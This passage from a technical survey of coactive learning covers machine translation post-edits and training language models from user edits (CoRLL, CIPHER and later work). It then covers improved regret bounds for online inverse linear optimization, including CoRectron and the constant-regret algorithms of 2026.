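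average regret ≤ (ξ_1 + … + ξ_T)/(αT) + 2R‖w*‖√(s_1² + … + s_T²)/(αT)

Sokolov and colleagues point out that this improves on the original bound if the squared scales add up to less than T. However, their version of α-informative feedback also multiplies the user's improvement by s_t. If every s_t were 0.1, the square root would shrink to a tenth, but so would the α that a given user achieves, and the bound would stay the same. Scaling can therefore help only if s_t varies from round to round.

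They also bound how far the expected average regret can exceed the observed average when the sentences are drawn at random from one source. With R = ‖w*‖ = 1 and 10,000 sentences, there is a 95% chance that the excess is no more than about 0.05.

The researchers ran their tests on 10,881 French news sentences, each with a machine translation into English and a human correction, called a *post-edit*. In the first test, a program simulated the user. The researchers fitted w* to 2,000 post-edited sentences, and the program searched the system's 1,000 best translations in order and returned the first one that closed a fraction α of the gap. Regret fell towards a low level at α = 0.1, 0.5 and 1. As in the search simulations, it differed by far less than a factor of ten between the weakest and the strongest feedback. Translations of unseen sentences also improved, and learning was faster with scaled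 updates.

The *translation edit rate*, roughly the number of edits per word needed to turn a translation into the human post-edit, measured real quality and agreed only loosely with utility. For 5,725 sentences, the list contained a translation that was strictly α-informative at α = 0.1. This translation was closer to the human post-edit than the system's first choice was in 52% of cases, and further from it in 24%. In another 1,155 cases, the program had to return a translation with slack, which was more often further away (47%) than closer (33%).

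### Corrections that the system could not have written

The second test used the human post-edits themselves. The translation system could have produced only 29% of them. The other 71% had no derivation in the system and therefore no features, so the update was impossible. Developers of such systems got around this by replacing the human translation with a *surrogate*, a translation that the system can produce. Sokolov and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the surrogate.

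| Surrogate | How it is chosen | Strictly α-informative | Did learning converge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Closest to the post-edit of everything the system can produce | – | No |
| Local | Closest to the post-edit in the list of 1,000 | 39% | No |
| Filtered | First in the list that is closer to the post-edit than the proposal | 46% or 48% (the paper gives both) | Partly |
| Hope | Best combination of closeness and the system's own score | 83% | Yes |

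The model learned worst from the surrogates closest to what the human wrote. A translation can share many words with the post-edit and still have features that no linear utility would favour, whereas the "hope" method stays near translations that the model can learn to prefer. Regret measured with a linear w* is bound to favour the "hope" surrogates, but the edit rate on unseen sentences showed the same pattern. As with clicks, a badly constructed ȳ_t counts as slack.

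The question about light corrections remained open because nobody made any in these tests. Sokolov and colleagues expected that the system could produce lightly edited translations more often than fully edited ones, and suggested letting users pick a better translation from the list. Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, then reduced the feedback required from users even further, learning from a single score for each proposed translation and no corrected text.

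Meanwhile, neural networks replaced phrase-based systems. A neural translator assigns some probability to any text, so it can in principle produce any post-edit. *Online Learning for Neural Machine Translation Post-editing* (2017) treats each post-edit as a new training example and reports that this significantly reduces the editing later translations need. But a neural network's score isn't a weighted sum of fixed features, so the coactive regret bound no longer applies.

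### Coactive training of a language model

Aaron Tucker (not the Tucker of the exoskeleton research), Brantley and colleagues at Cornell extended the theory to large language models in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (2024). Joachims was again a co-author. In their typical case, a customer service agent corrects a language model's draft reply before sending it. The customer's complaint is the context x_t, the draft is y_t and the edited reply is ȳ_t. The system infers only that ȳ_t is better than y_t.

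Their theorem covers any method that learns a scoring function from such pairs and always proposes the text with the highest score:

average regret ≤ (ξ_1 + … + ξ_T)/(αT) + L_T/(αT)

L_T, the method's cumulative loss on the pairs, adds up the utility lost in each round by choosing whichever of the two texts the current function scores higher. The proof of the bound uses the fact that the system proposed y_t because no other text scored higher. The function therefore ranks y_t above ȳ_t, so the loss in that round is exactly the utility gained from the user's improvement. The bound then follows from the definition of α-informative feedback.

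For the preference perceptron, L_T is at most 2R‖w*‖√T, which recovers the old theorem. No comparable limit is known for a large neural network, and Tucker and colleagues say that one can't expect a similar formula. The new theorem therefore guarantees that regret vanishes if the network's mistakes on pairs become rare or small, but only experiments can show whether they do.

Their algorithm, CoRLL, replaces the perceptron's update with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a standard way of training language models on preferences. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model writes y in the context x, and π_0(y|x) the probability before training. DPO treats

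β log(π(y|x)/π_0(y|x))

as the model's score for y, where β is a constant. It adjusts the network to increase log σ(z), where z is the score of the edited text minus that of the draft and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the probability that the model assigns to the user's preference. At the start both scores are zero and σ is 0.5. Suppose that training has doubled the probability of the edited text and halved that of the draft. With β = 0.1, z is about 0.14 and σ has risen only to about 0.53, so the same pair would still push the model in the same direction.

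If the score were linear, a gradient step here would add the same feature difference Δ_t as the perceptron, but multiplied by σ(−w_t · Δ_t). The argmax step makes w_t · Δ_t zero or negative, so this factor lies between ½ and 1. For strictly α-informative feedback, the perceptron's proof then still holds, with a bound at most twice as large.

Finding a language model's highest-scoring text is infeasible, so CoRLL samples k texts and proposes the one with the highest score. In the tests on larger models k was 1, so the proposal was a random sample. The edited text may then already score higher than the draft, in which case the proof no longer holds. Tucker and colleagues reply that the only harm in such a round is that the model learns little from it. But the user also received the worse draft, and further training removes this part of the regret only if it makes bad samples rare. On a smaller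 model, raising k from 1 to 3 clearly helped, but raising it to 9 added little.

### Tests with simulated editors

Tucker and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and a 13-billion-parameter model to act as a helpful assistant. Collecting edits from people would have cost too much, so another language model, the "expert", stood in for the user. The researchers had trained the expert on existing preference data, and they used its DPO score as the true utility.

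The expert gave two kinds of feedback. In one, it wrote five answers and returned the worst one that still beat the draft. In the other, it rewrote only the end of the draft, which was the last 5 or 10 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a summary and the last 10 or 20 of an assistant's answer. The model's utility rose in every case, even when the expert rewrote only five tokens. People would probably fix the worst words rather than the last ones, so their edits could be more informative.

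For comparison, Tucker and colleagues also trained on pairs in which the model wrote both answers and the expert picked the better one. They then used GPT-4 to judge the trained models against the starting model.

| GPT-4's judgement | Expert writes one answer | The same, with mistakes | Model writes both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: better than the starting model's | 67.4% | 67.3% | 56.0% |
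| Summaries: closer to the expert's | 85.3% | 83.4% | 75.1% |
| Assistant: better than the starting model's | 58.8% | 58.9% | 54.4% |
| Assistant: closer to the expert's | 92.4% | 87.5% | 82.8% |

In the middle column, the expert returned its best answer even when the draft was better. This happened more often as the model improved, and late in training over 35% of the pairs for summaries and over 45% for the assistant ranked the worse answer higher. The results hardly suffered, but the returned answer was the best of five, so it was probably only a little worse than the draft. These tests are good evidence that the method tolerates many small mistakes, but they don't cover an editor who makes large ones.

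The table is also limited to answers that the expert wrote from scratch. The tests with real edits of a draft have learning curves but are not included in the comparison. The expert also appears to have been a fine-tuned copy of the learner's starting model. If so, the learner could represent the expert's utility function exactly, much like the linear utilities in the early search simulations. A learner may not be able to represent a human editor's utility function exactly.

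### When the system writes both answers

Ordinary preference training, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses pairs like those in the last column. The system writes two answers and a person, usually a paid annotator, picks one. This is the dueling bandit setting, and it has the same weakness as in search. If the model never uses the tone that a customer wants, choosing between its answers can't reveal that tone, whereas the customer service agent can show it by writing one sentence.

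An edit also limits where the two texts differ. A language model computes a text's probability one token at a time, given the tokens before it. If the agent changes only the closing sentence, the probabilities of everything before it are the same in both texts and cancel out of the DPO comparison, as shared features cancel in Collins's perceptron. Two independently written answers usually differ from the first few words on, so it is hard to determine which difference decided the choice.

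Training on comparisons remains an active field, partly because choosing is easy. Each choice gives little information, but pooling data from many users can make up for this. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) describes CODuel, an algorithm that learns about each user separately at first, then starts using data from earlier users once it has seen at least eight users. Using this data lowered excess regret per user by 14% to 16% among the first quarter of users to arrive and by 27% to 31% among the last quarter.

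Tucker and colleagues note that developers rarely face a choice between edits and comparisons. If people already edit the drafts they use, the edits cost nothing extra, whereas developers have to commission comparisons. Tucker and colleagues add that users should know when a company collects their edits, and that the method favours companies that already have many users.

Their comparison doesn't measure effort. Picking an answer takes seconds, while writing one may take minutes, so an edit requested only as training data might not be worth the extra time even if it carries more information.

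### Writing the preferences down

Edits can also be used to change a model's prompt instead of its weights. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) keep the language model fixed and learn a plain-English description of the user's preferences. Training a separate model for each of millions of users would be expensive, and it could invalidate the original model's safety testing. A description takes little storage, and the user can read and correct it.

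Their algorithm, CIPHER, works in four steps:

1. It finds the k earlier contexts most similar to the new one and has the language model merge their preference descriptions into one.
2. It adds this description to the prompt and generates a text.
3. The user edits the text.
4. If the edit is large enough, the language model writes a description that would explain it. Otherwise CIPHER stores the description it has just used.

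The measure of success is the total edit distance, meaning the number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced. There is no regret bound.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER over 200 rounds of summarizing documents and 200 of writing emails. GPT-4 simulated a user whose preferences depended on the source of the document. Summaries of Wikipedia pages, for example, had to be brief and in bullet points, while summaries of news articles had to be written as stories for young children. The researchers first asked GPT-4 whether the text needed editing, because it always made an edit when asked directly for one. The table shows the total edit distance, with the most successful version of CIPHER for each task.

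| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all documents, updated every round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Similar past edits shown as examples | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preferences supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER cut editing by about 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. That is 37% of the reduction a perfect description of the user's preferences would have achieved for summaries, and 78% for emails. Using a single description for all documents did worse on summaries than no learning, presumably because some summaries called for bullet points and others for a children's story.

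Two tests with human evaluators gave CIPHER some support. In the first, seven people compared its summaries with ones based on past examples, and the majority preferred CIPHER's in 11 of 15 pairs. In the second, three other people edited a mixed set of 20 summaries to fit a preference they had been given. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the true preference. As in the first study of pushes on a robot arm, they were correcting towards somebody else's preference, so the test gives little evidence of how people edit for themselves.

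### Three uses of the same edit

The most direct successor so far is *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026), which returns to changing the model's weights. It starts from a log of past edits, each of which supports three kinds of training. The system can imitate the edited text, learn that the edited text is better than the draft, or learn to minimize the edit distance.

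Imitation is the simplest approach, but it treats a half-finished correction as the ideal. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study questions with many equally good answers, such as a programming task with millions of working solutions. They prove that training a model to make the example answers as likely as possible can fail even when every example is excellent, because which correct answer a person writes may follow no learnable pattern. Their alternative learns what makes an answer good, and the number of examples it needs doesn't depend on how many answers there are. It is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the people who wrote the examples. When slack is zero, the coactive bound instead compares the system with the best possible answer, which its users may never write.

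For the preference method, Misra and colleagues need an assumption about how people edit:

q(y′|x, y)/q(y|x, y′) = π*(y′|x)/π*(y|x)

Here q(y′|x, y) is the probability that a user who sees y turns it into y′, and π* is the model that best balances needing little editing against staying close to the original model. If π* is three times as likely to write A as B, users must turn B into A three times as often as they turn A into B. Users may therefore sometimes make a text worse, as with feedback that is α-informative only on average. The log of edits then fits the statistical model of preferences that DPO assumes. A second condition is that a user has some chance of turning any draft into the best answer. Coactive learning does not require this, but it does require users to close a fixed share of the gap between the draft and the best answer, apart from slack.

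Misra and colleagues prove bounds for all three methods and find that none is always best, because the ranking depends on the users, the data and the type of model. They therefore train one model with each method and a fourth with a mixture of imitation and preference. During use, the system treats the four models as arms of a bandit, trying each and then mostly using the one that has needed the least editing, while occasionally retrying the others. They also give an algorithm whose average regret goes to zero when the system has no log and learns only during use.

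In tests adapted from Gao and colleagues' two tasks, again with simulated users, this combination did better than any single method and coped with users who edited differently from those in the log. Regret here measures the amount of editing plus a penalty for departing from the original model, rather than lost utility as in coactive learning.

### What an edit leaves unclear

Edits reflect effort as well as preference. A user may leave a clumsy paragraph alone because rewriting it would take ten minutes. Coactive learning allows for incomplete edits through a lower α or slack, but neither helps with a flaw that nobody fixes.

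Edit distance is more vulnerable to the problem. Changing "approved" to "rejected" in a letter edits one word, while turning a paragraph into bullet points may edit dozens, so a system that minimizes editing would correct the layout first. Misra and colleagues' combination includes a model trained on preferences, but it still chooses between models by edit distance.

A correction may also not be an improvement. In *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, Sporring (2026) reviews systems that learn from people's corrections to outlines in medical and other images, and warns that an arbitrary correction need not satisfy the assumptions of coactive learning, even in the versions that permit slack or require improvement only on average. A few painted pixels mark an error but don't provide a better outline, and it's unclear whether the user checked the surrounding pixels. Likewise, a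 user who edits a letter may not have checked the sentences they left unchanged. Enough slack would cover these cases, but the bound may then guarantee nothing.

Sporring also cautions that making fewer marks doesn't necessarily take less effort. In one comparison that matched the time spent, two annotators either corrected a model's outlines or labelled images in full. The resulting models' measurements of new images agreed with the reference about equally well (R² of 0.80 and 0.75, a difference well within the margin of error). With only two annotators, both of whom co-wrote the study, the comparison doesn't show that corrections are better than full labelling, or that they are as good.

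When a user doesn't edit an answer, CIPHER takes this as approval, while CoRLL makes no update. Other signals can partly make up for the missing edits. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded mouse movements and gaze from 59 online workers as they read a chatbot's answers. Adding these signals to a model that predicts preferences raised its accuracy from 55% to 64%. Many users complain in their next message instead of editing. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) has the language model itself classify users' replies as positive, neutral or negative. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that using the content of complaints improved a model on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

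Finally, the edited text may be one that the model would almost never write. In translation, this made most post-edits unusable. A language model can compute a probability for any text, and DPO uses the change in that probability since the start of training, so a phrase isn't penalized just for being rare. Small edits also keep most of the model's own wording. It is unknown whether this is enough when people rewrite heavily, because the simulated editors were language models and probably wrote text that was fairly likely under the trained models.

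*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), from Meta, describes training a chatbot partly to earn "love" reactions, a simpler signal than edits. These reactions rose by 28% in tests with users of a live service. Reacting takes one tap, so a company can collect far more reactions than edits, but a reaction doesn't provide a better answer.

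## Tighter regret bounds, 2017–2026

The preference perceptron's upper bound on cumulative regret grows like √T. Between 2017 and 2026, researchers working on a slightly different problem found algorithms whose total regret stops growing. Their field, *inverse optimization*, infers what someone is maximizing from the decisions they make. According to Sakaue and colleagues, its early uses included estimating underground structure from seismic waves in geophysics.

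### The same interaction in another field

In 2017, Andreas Bärmann, Sebastian Pokutta and Oskar Schneider turned inverse optimization into an online problem. In each round, the system sees a set of available actions, recommends one, and then sees which one the user chose. In *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (2026), Cai, Gupta and colleagues compare the system to a medical resident who recommends a treatment for each patient and then sees what the attending physician decides. The resident is never told how the attending weighs side effects against recovery time, or how much worse the recommended treatment was than the attending's choice.

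The interaction in *online inverse linear optimization*, also known as contextual recommendation, is nearly the same as in coactive learning. Each action is a list of numbers, like the feature vector φ(x_t, y), and its utility is its inner product with unknown weights w*. The recommended action corresponds to y_t and the user's action to ȳ_t.

The difference is what researchers assume about the user. Most results require the user to choose the best available action every time, which is coactive learning with α = 1 and no slack. Some allow worse choices but measure regret against the user's action instead of the best one. If the customer in the film example never discovers film B, regret against the customer's choices is 0.12 in round 1 and zero afterwards, while regret against the best film keeps growing by 0.24 per round.

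### From √T to d log T

Bärmann and colleagues used −Δ_t as a gradient, where Δ_t is again the returned object's features minus the proposed object's. Shivaswamy and Joachims had described the same method for coactive learning in 2015. With gradient descent, this method gives the preference perceptron's update, followed by a projection that keeps the weights in a fixed region. Cumulative regret grows like √T. Apart from the argmax and the projection, each round takes about d operations.

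For general online problems with linear losses, √T is the best possible rate. In coactive learning, however, the user's choice gives the system more information than an arbitrary loss would. The choice is at least as good as the proposal, so w* · Δ_t ≥ 0, and the system chose the proposal by argmax, so w_t · Δ_t ≤ 0. Each correction therefore defines a plane that separates the true weights from the current guess, and the system can rule out everything on the guess's side.

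In 2021, Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel used this to bound regret by a multiple of d⁴ log T. They tracked the region where w* could still be and guessed its centre. Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues improved the bound to a multiple of d log T the same year by using the region's centre of gravity. But every correction adds a boundary to the region, so the computation slows over time. Sakaue and colleagues estimate that the centre-of-gravity method takes at least d⁵T³ operations per round, which is about 10¹⁴ for 10 features and 1,000 rounds.

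A 2025 method achieved d log T regret without keeping track of the region. It adds a squared term to the linear loss and applies the online Newton step, the 2007 algorithm that Shivaswamy and Joachims had adapted for their second-order perceptron. The work per round no longer depends on T, but it includes a projection that usually takes about d³ operations.

### CoRectron

In March 2026, Sakaue removed the projection with an algorithm called CoRectron. The projection limits the length of the weight vector, but that length doesn't affect which object scores highest, so it can vary freely.

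CoRectron keeps the sum of all feature differences so far,

v_t = Δ_1 + … + Δ_t

and a d × d matrix that starts at λ times the identity matrix I:

A_t = λI + Δ_1Δ_1ᵀ + … + Δ_tΔ_tᵀ

The next weights are

w_{t+1} = A_t⁻¹ v_t

The preference perceptron would use the vector v_t as its weights if it had received the same feedback. Multiplying v_t by A_t⁻¹ shrinks it most in directions that have already received a lot of feedback. If λ is very large, A_t is almost a multiple of the identity, and CoRectron proposes nearly the same objects as the perceptron.

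In the film example, the customer replaced A with C in round 1 and C with B in round 2. The perceptron's weights for action and humour were then (−0.2, 0.6), so it proposed C again in round 3. With λ = 0.1, CoRectron turns the same sum into (1.10, 1.85). Both corrections mostly traded one feature for the other, so the matrix discounts that direction and gives relatively more weight to the weaker evidence that the customer likes both. The new weights rank the films B, C, A, which is the customer's true order. The service therefore proposes B from round 3 on, and total regret is 0.60 instead of 0.84.

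Unlike the perceptron's step size, λ can change what the system proposes. With λ = 1, the service proposes C once more in round 3, and total regret is again 0.84. Sakaue reports that in experiments CoRectron was stable across settings, ran faster than the 2025 method, and had lower regret.

### Where the logarithm comes from

The proof resembles the perceptron's, but it measures the sum v_t with the matrix A_t:

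Φ_t = v_t · A_t⁻¹v_t

This quantity can grow only slowly. The system proposed the object with the highest score, so w_t · Δ_t ≤ 0, which Sakaue calls the sign condition. Let ν_t stand for w_t · Δ_t, and let

μ_t = Δ_t · A_{t−1}⁻¹Δ_t

The number μ_t is large if the correction points in a new direction and small if the system has had many corrections like it. A standard formula for updating the inverse matrix gives

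Φ_t − Φ_{t−1} = (μ_t + 2ν_t − ν_t²)/(1 + μ_t) ≤ μ_t/(1 + μ_t)

where the inequality holds because ν_t is never positive. If corrections keep pointing in the same direction, μ_t falls roughly like 1/t, and the sum of these terms grows only like log T.

The determinant of A_t makes this precise for any number of directions. Each round multiplies it by 1 + μ_t, and μ_t/(1 + μ_t) is at most log(1 + μ_t). Adding up the rounds gives

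Φ_T ≤ H_T, where H_T = log(det A_T/λᵈ) ≤ d log(1 + 4R²T/(λd))

The last step is to relate this to utility. Let a_t = w* · Δ_t be the user's improvement in round t, and I_T the sum of all T improvements. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied with the matrix A_T, gives

I_T² ≤ (λ‖w*‖² + a_1² + … + a_T²) H_T

If every improvement is between 0 and some number B, then a_t² is at most B times a_t, and the squares add up to at most B I_T. Therefore

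I_T² ≤ (λ‖w*‖² + B I_T) H_T

The total improvement now appears on both sides, so it can't be much larger than B H_T. Solving for it gives

I_T ≤ B H_T + ‖w*‖√(λH_T)

If the user always returns the best object, I_T is the cumulative regret, which therefore grows no faster than d log T.

With R = ‖w*‖ = 1, B is at most 2. For 10 features and Sakaue's choice of λ = B²d, this bound is about 135 after 10,000 rounds and 245 after a million. The preference perceptron's bound at those points is 200 and 2,000. With 700 features, as in the Yahoo data, this bound drops below the perceptron's only after about 13 million rounds.

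CoRectron is closely related to the second-order preference perceptron of 2015, which uses the same kind of matrix to scale only the latest correction. CoRectron applies the latest matrix to the sum of all corrections, so new feedback also changes how much the old feedback counts. Without the projection, CoRectron takes about d² operations per round instead of d³. Its theorem bounds lost utility directly, while the 2015 theorem is about strongly convex losses.

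Sakaue named CoRectron after another second-order perceptron, a 2005 classification method. That method's mistake bounds contain terms that can become arbitrarily large when examples lie close to the boundary between classes. CoRectron avoids this problem because regret measures lost utility, and choosing the worse of two nearly equal objects loses very little utility.

### Totals that stop growing

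A logarithmic bound still grows without limit as the number of rounds T increases. Gollapudi and colleagues had already found a method in 2021 whose total regret stays bounded however long it runs, but their bound is exponential in d log d. Ignoring constants, that is dᵈ, or ten billion for 10 features. In August 2026, Dewasurendra reduced the bound to a constant multiple of d, using a method whose computation per round grows like T to a power proportional to d.

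Cai and colleagues made this practical in September, with about d² operations per round. They also keep a matrix A_t, which starts at the identity. Let u_t be Δ_t rescaled to length 1. The update is

A_{t+1} = A_t + (τ/s_t) u_t u_tᵀ, where s_t = √(u_t · A_t⁻¹u_t)

The weights then move by a fixed multiple of A_{t+1}⁻¹u_t. The number s_t is 1 in a direction with no earlier feedback and shrinks as feedback accumulates, so dividing by s_t makes the matrix grow faster in directions with more earlier feedback.

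With a single feature, this division makes s_t² fall like 1/t² instead of 1/t, so its sum converges instead of growing like log T. For d features, Cai and colleagues track the trace of A_t^(−1/2) (the sum of its diagonal entries). The trace starts at d, can't fall below zero, and drops by at least τs_t²/4 with every correction, so the sum of all the s_t² is at most 4d/τ, however many rounds there are. When R = ‖w*‖ = 1, total regret is at most about 21d.

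Later in September, *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* lowered the bound on total regret to a multiple of √d, which is the best possible. The method compares the available actions in pairs and picks one at random from a balanced distribution, so the bound is on expected regret. The result is mainly of theoretical interest. The proven constant is 2²¹, or about two million, so the bound is lower than 21d only with more than about ten billion features. The number of argmax computations per round can also grow as dT raised to a power proportional to d.

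In October, *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) reached the same rate without randomness and in polynomial time, with total regret below 13√d. Its method modifies the algorithm of Cai and colleagues, which must keep each increase of the matrix small because the increases are permanent. The new method makes much larger increases but cancels each one when the weights have moved far enough along its direction.

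Without the cancellations, these large increases would stop learning. If every correction pointed in the same direction and the true weights were a distance of 1 away, the steps would shrink so fast that the weights could never move further than 3/√d, or 0.3 with 100 features.

AI systems produced the main proofs in both of these Google papers. Cai and colleagues report that a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro found theirs with no human input after the initial prompt. Gupta and colleagues used a system built on Gemini 4. The researchers checked the proofs themselves, and Gupta and colleagues also report a verification in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

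The table summarizes the bounds for users who always choose the best action, leaving out constant factors.

| Method | Cumulative regret | Work per round, apart from one argmax |
|---|---|---|
| Bärmann and colleagues, 2017 | √T | d, plus a simple projection |
| Besbes and colleagues, 2021 | d⁴ log T | Polynomial in d and T |
| Gollapudi and colleagues, 2021 | d log T | Polynomial in d and T |
| Sakaue and colleagues, 2025 | d log T | d², plus a projection of about d³ |
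| CoRectron, March 2026 | d log T | d² |
| Dewasurendra, August 2026 | d | T to a power proportional to d |
| Cai and colleagues, September 2026 | d | d² |
| Multiscale matrix weights, September 2026 | √d (expected) | dT to a power proportional to d |
| Gupta and colleagues, October 2026 | √d | d² log T on average, in the faster version |

Gupta and colleagues leave open whether a method can reach √d with work per round that doesn't depend on T at all.

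### Why the lower bound of 2012 still holds

If total regret stops growing, average regret shrinks like 1/T. This is consistent with the 1/√T lower bound of Shivaswamy and Joachims because their construction adds a new feature in every round, so d equals T and a total regret of √d is √T, or 1/√T per round.

With d fixed, essentially the same construction gives the current lower bound. On average, even a randomized system gets half of the first d rounds wrong and loses 2/√d on each of those, or √d in total. Dewasurendra states a lower bound that grows like d, but Cai and colleagues point out that it uses true weights of +1 or −1, which give w* a length of √d instead of 1. When w* is rescaled to length 1, this bound also grows like √d.

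The preference perceptron's bound of 2√T doesn't depend on the number of features, d, so it remains the better guarantee early on. With 700 features, the bound of Gupta and colleagues is about 337, which is lower than 2√T after about 28,000 rounds. The bound of Cai and colleagues falls below 2√T after about 53 million rounds. None of these new bounds improves on 2√T when a system has more features than rounds.

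### From the best answer to a better one

Coactive learning needs a guarantee for users who improve the answer without finding the best one. For such users, I_T is the cumulative regret against the returned objects. As in the perceptron's proof, the definition of α-informative feedback then gives

cumulative regret ≤ (I_T + ξ_1 + … + ξ_T)/α

Without slack, regret against the best object is therefore at most 1/α times regret against the object the user returns. Any algorithm that bounds I_T for users who merely improve the answer also has a coactive guarantee.

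CoRectron is such an algorithm. The sign condition depends only on the argmax step, and the bound on Φ_T holds for any feature differences that satisfy it. The user's behaviour matters only in the step that replaces a_t² with B times a_t, which requires that no improvement be negative. With strictly α-informative feedback, this gives

cumulative regret ≤ (B H_T + ‖w*‖√(λH_T))/α

Sakaue's logarithmic theorem assumes optimal actions, so this inequality follows from his proof but not from the theorem as stated.

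Cai and colleagues do state the corresponding result for their algorithm. They point out that each treatment the attending physician chooses only has to be at least as good as the resident's recommendation, by the attending's own criterion, and needn't be the best. The bound then limits how far the recommendations fall short of the attending's actual choices. Gupta and colleagues make the same observation about their algorithm. Dividing by α turns these results into coactive guarantees, with total regret of at most about 21d/α and 13√d/α.

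Suppose a user closes half of every gap, there are 10 features, and R = ‖w*‖ = 1. The second of these bounds then limits total regret to about 81, however long the system runs. It guarantees an average regret of at most 0.1 after about 800 rounds and at most 0.01 after about 8,000, compared with 1,600 and 160,000 rounds under the preference perceptron's bound.

The limit on I_T also lowers the maximum number of corrections a user may have to make. If each correction improves utility by at least ε, the user makes at most 13√d/ε corrections, compared with 4/ε² for the perceptron. With d = 10 features and ε = 0.01, the maximum is about 4,000 instead of 40,000.

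Some results that assume optimal choices don't carry over to users who only improve the system's answer. Oki and Sakaue (2026), in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, study choices with an exchange structure, such as picking 5 films out of 100 when each film has its own value. If the customer picks the best five, each must be worth at least as much as any of the 95 left out, which gives 475 comparisons. Oki and Sakaue use such comparisons to obtain a total regret proportional to d log d. An improved selection shows only that the new five are worth more in total than the old five, so a system that drew all 475 conclusions could learn a false order. The proof for the randomized √d method also assumes that the user's action is exactly optimal.

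The algorithms that carry over still need an exact argmax, which Sakaue names as a limitation of CoRectron. This requirement rules out applying them directly to sampled robot trajectories or a language model's drafts. The utility must also be linear in a known feature map, although a kernel version of CoRectron allows the weights on an action to depend nonlinearly on the context. The kernel version's computation per round grows like t².

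### Users who sometimes make the answer worse

Real users also make mistakes. Sakaue and colleagues measure these by D_T, the total amount by which the user's actions fall short of the best ones. They bound regret against the user's actions by a multiple of

d log T + √(D_T d log T)

Their method runs about log T copies of the learner with different step sizes. CoRectron gets the same kind of bound without any change to the algorithm:

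I_T ≤ B H_T + ‖w*‖√(λH_T) + √(2B D_T H_T)

For coactive learning, D_T is a harsh measure because it grows even when the user improves every answer but only partway. CoRectron's proof allows a milder measure, N_T, which is the total utility lost in rounds where the user made the answer worse. Incomplete improvements add nothing to N_T. The squared improvements add up to at most B(I_T + 2N_T), so N_T can replace D_T in the bound.

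In November 2026, Sakaue (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search*, removed the logarithm from this kind of bound. The method extends the cancellations of Gupta and colleagues and combines several learners, so it doesn't need to know D_T in advance. When the weights and actions have length at most 1, regret against the user's actions is at most a multiple of

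√d + d^(1/4)√D_T

The underlying theorem uses a quantity that is never larger than N_T, so N_T can take the place of D_T here too. Combined with the conversion above, this gives

cumulative regret ≤ (ξ_1 + … + ξ_T)/α + c(√d + d^(1/4)√N_T)/α

for some constant c.

This also covers users whose feedback is good only on average. Suppose it is expected α-informative with no slack. An improvement can't exceed the gap and must average at least α times the gap, so the expected harm in a round is at most 1 − α times the gap. The expected value of N_T is then at most 1 − α times the expected cumulative regret, which this calculation calls r. Taking averages in the bound gives

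αr ≤ c(√d + d^(1/4)√((1 − α)r))

and solving for r gives a limit proportional to √d/α². A user who spoils one answer in four can therefore still teach the system with a finite expected total regret. The price is a factor of 1/α² instead of 1/α.

Gupta and colleagues treat such mistakes as corruption. They state that regret is at most a multiple of √d + C, where C is the total size of the violations, but only sketch the proof. Their method doesn't require knowing C. The method of Cai and colleagues requires an upper limit on C, and its regret bound has d in place of √d.

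The choice between the two kinds of regret matters most when users often choose suboptimal actions. Oki and Sakaue note that if users do so in only C rounds, regret against the best actions exceeds regret against the users' actions by at most a constant multiple of C. If users choose suboptimal actions in every round, the difference can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. In coactive learning, this difference appears as the sum of the slacks, which the new algorithms don't reduce.
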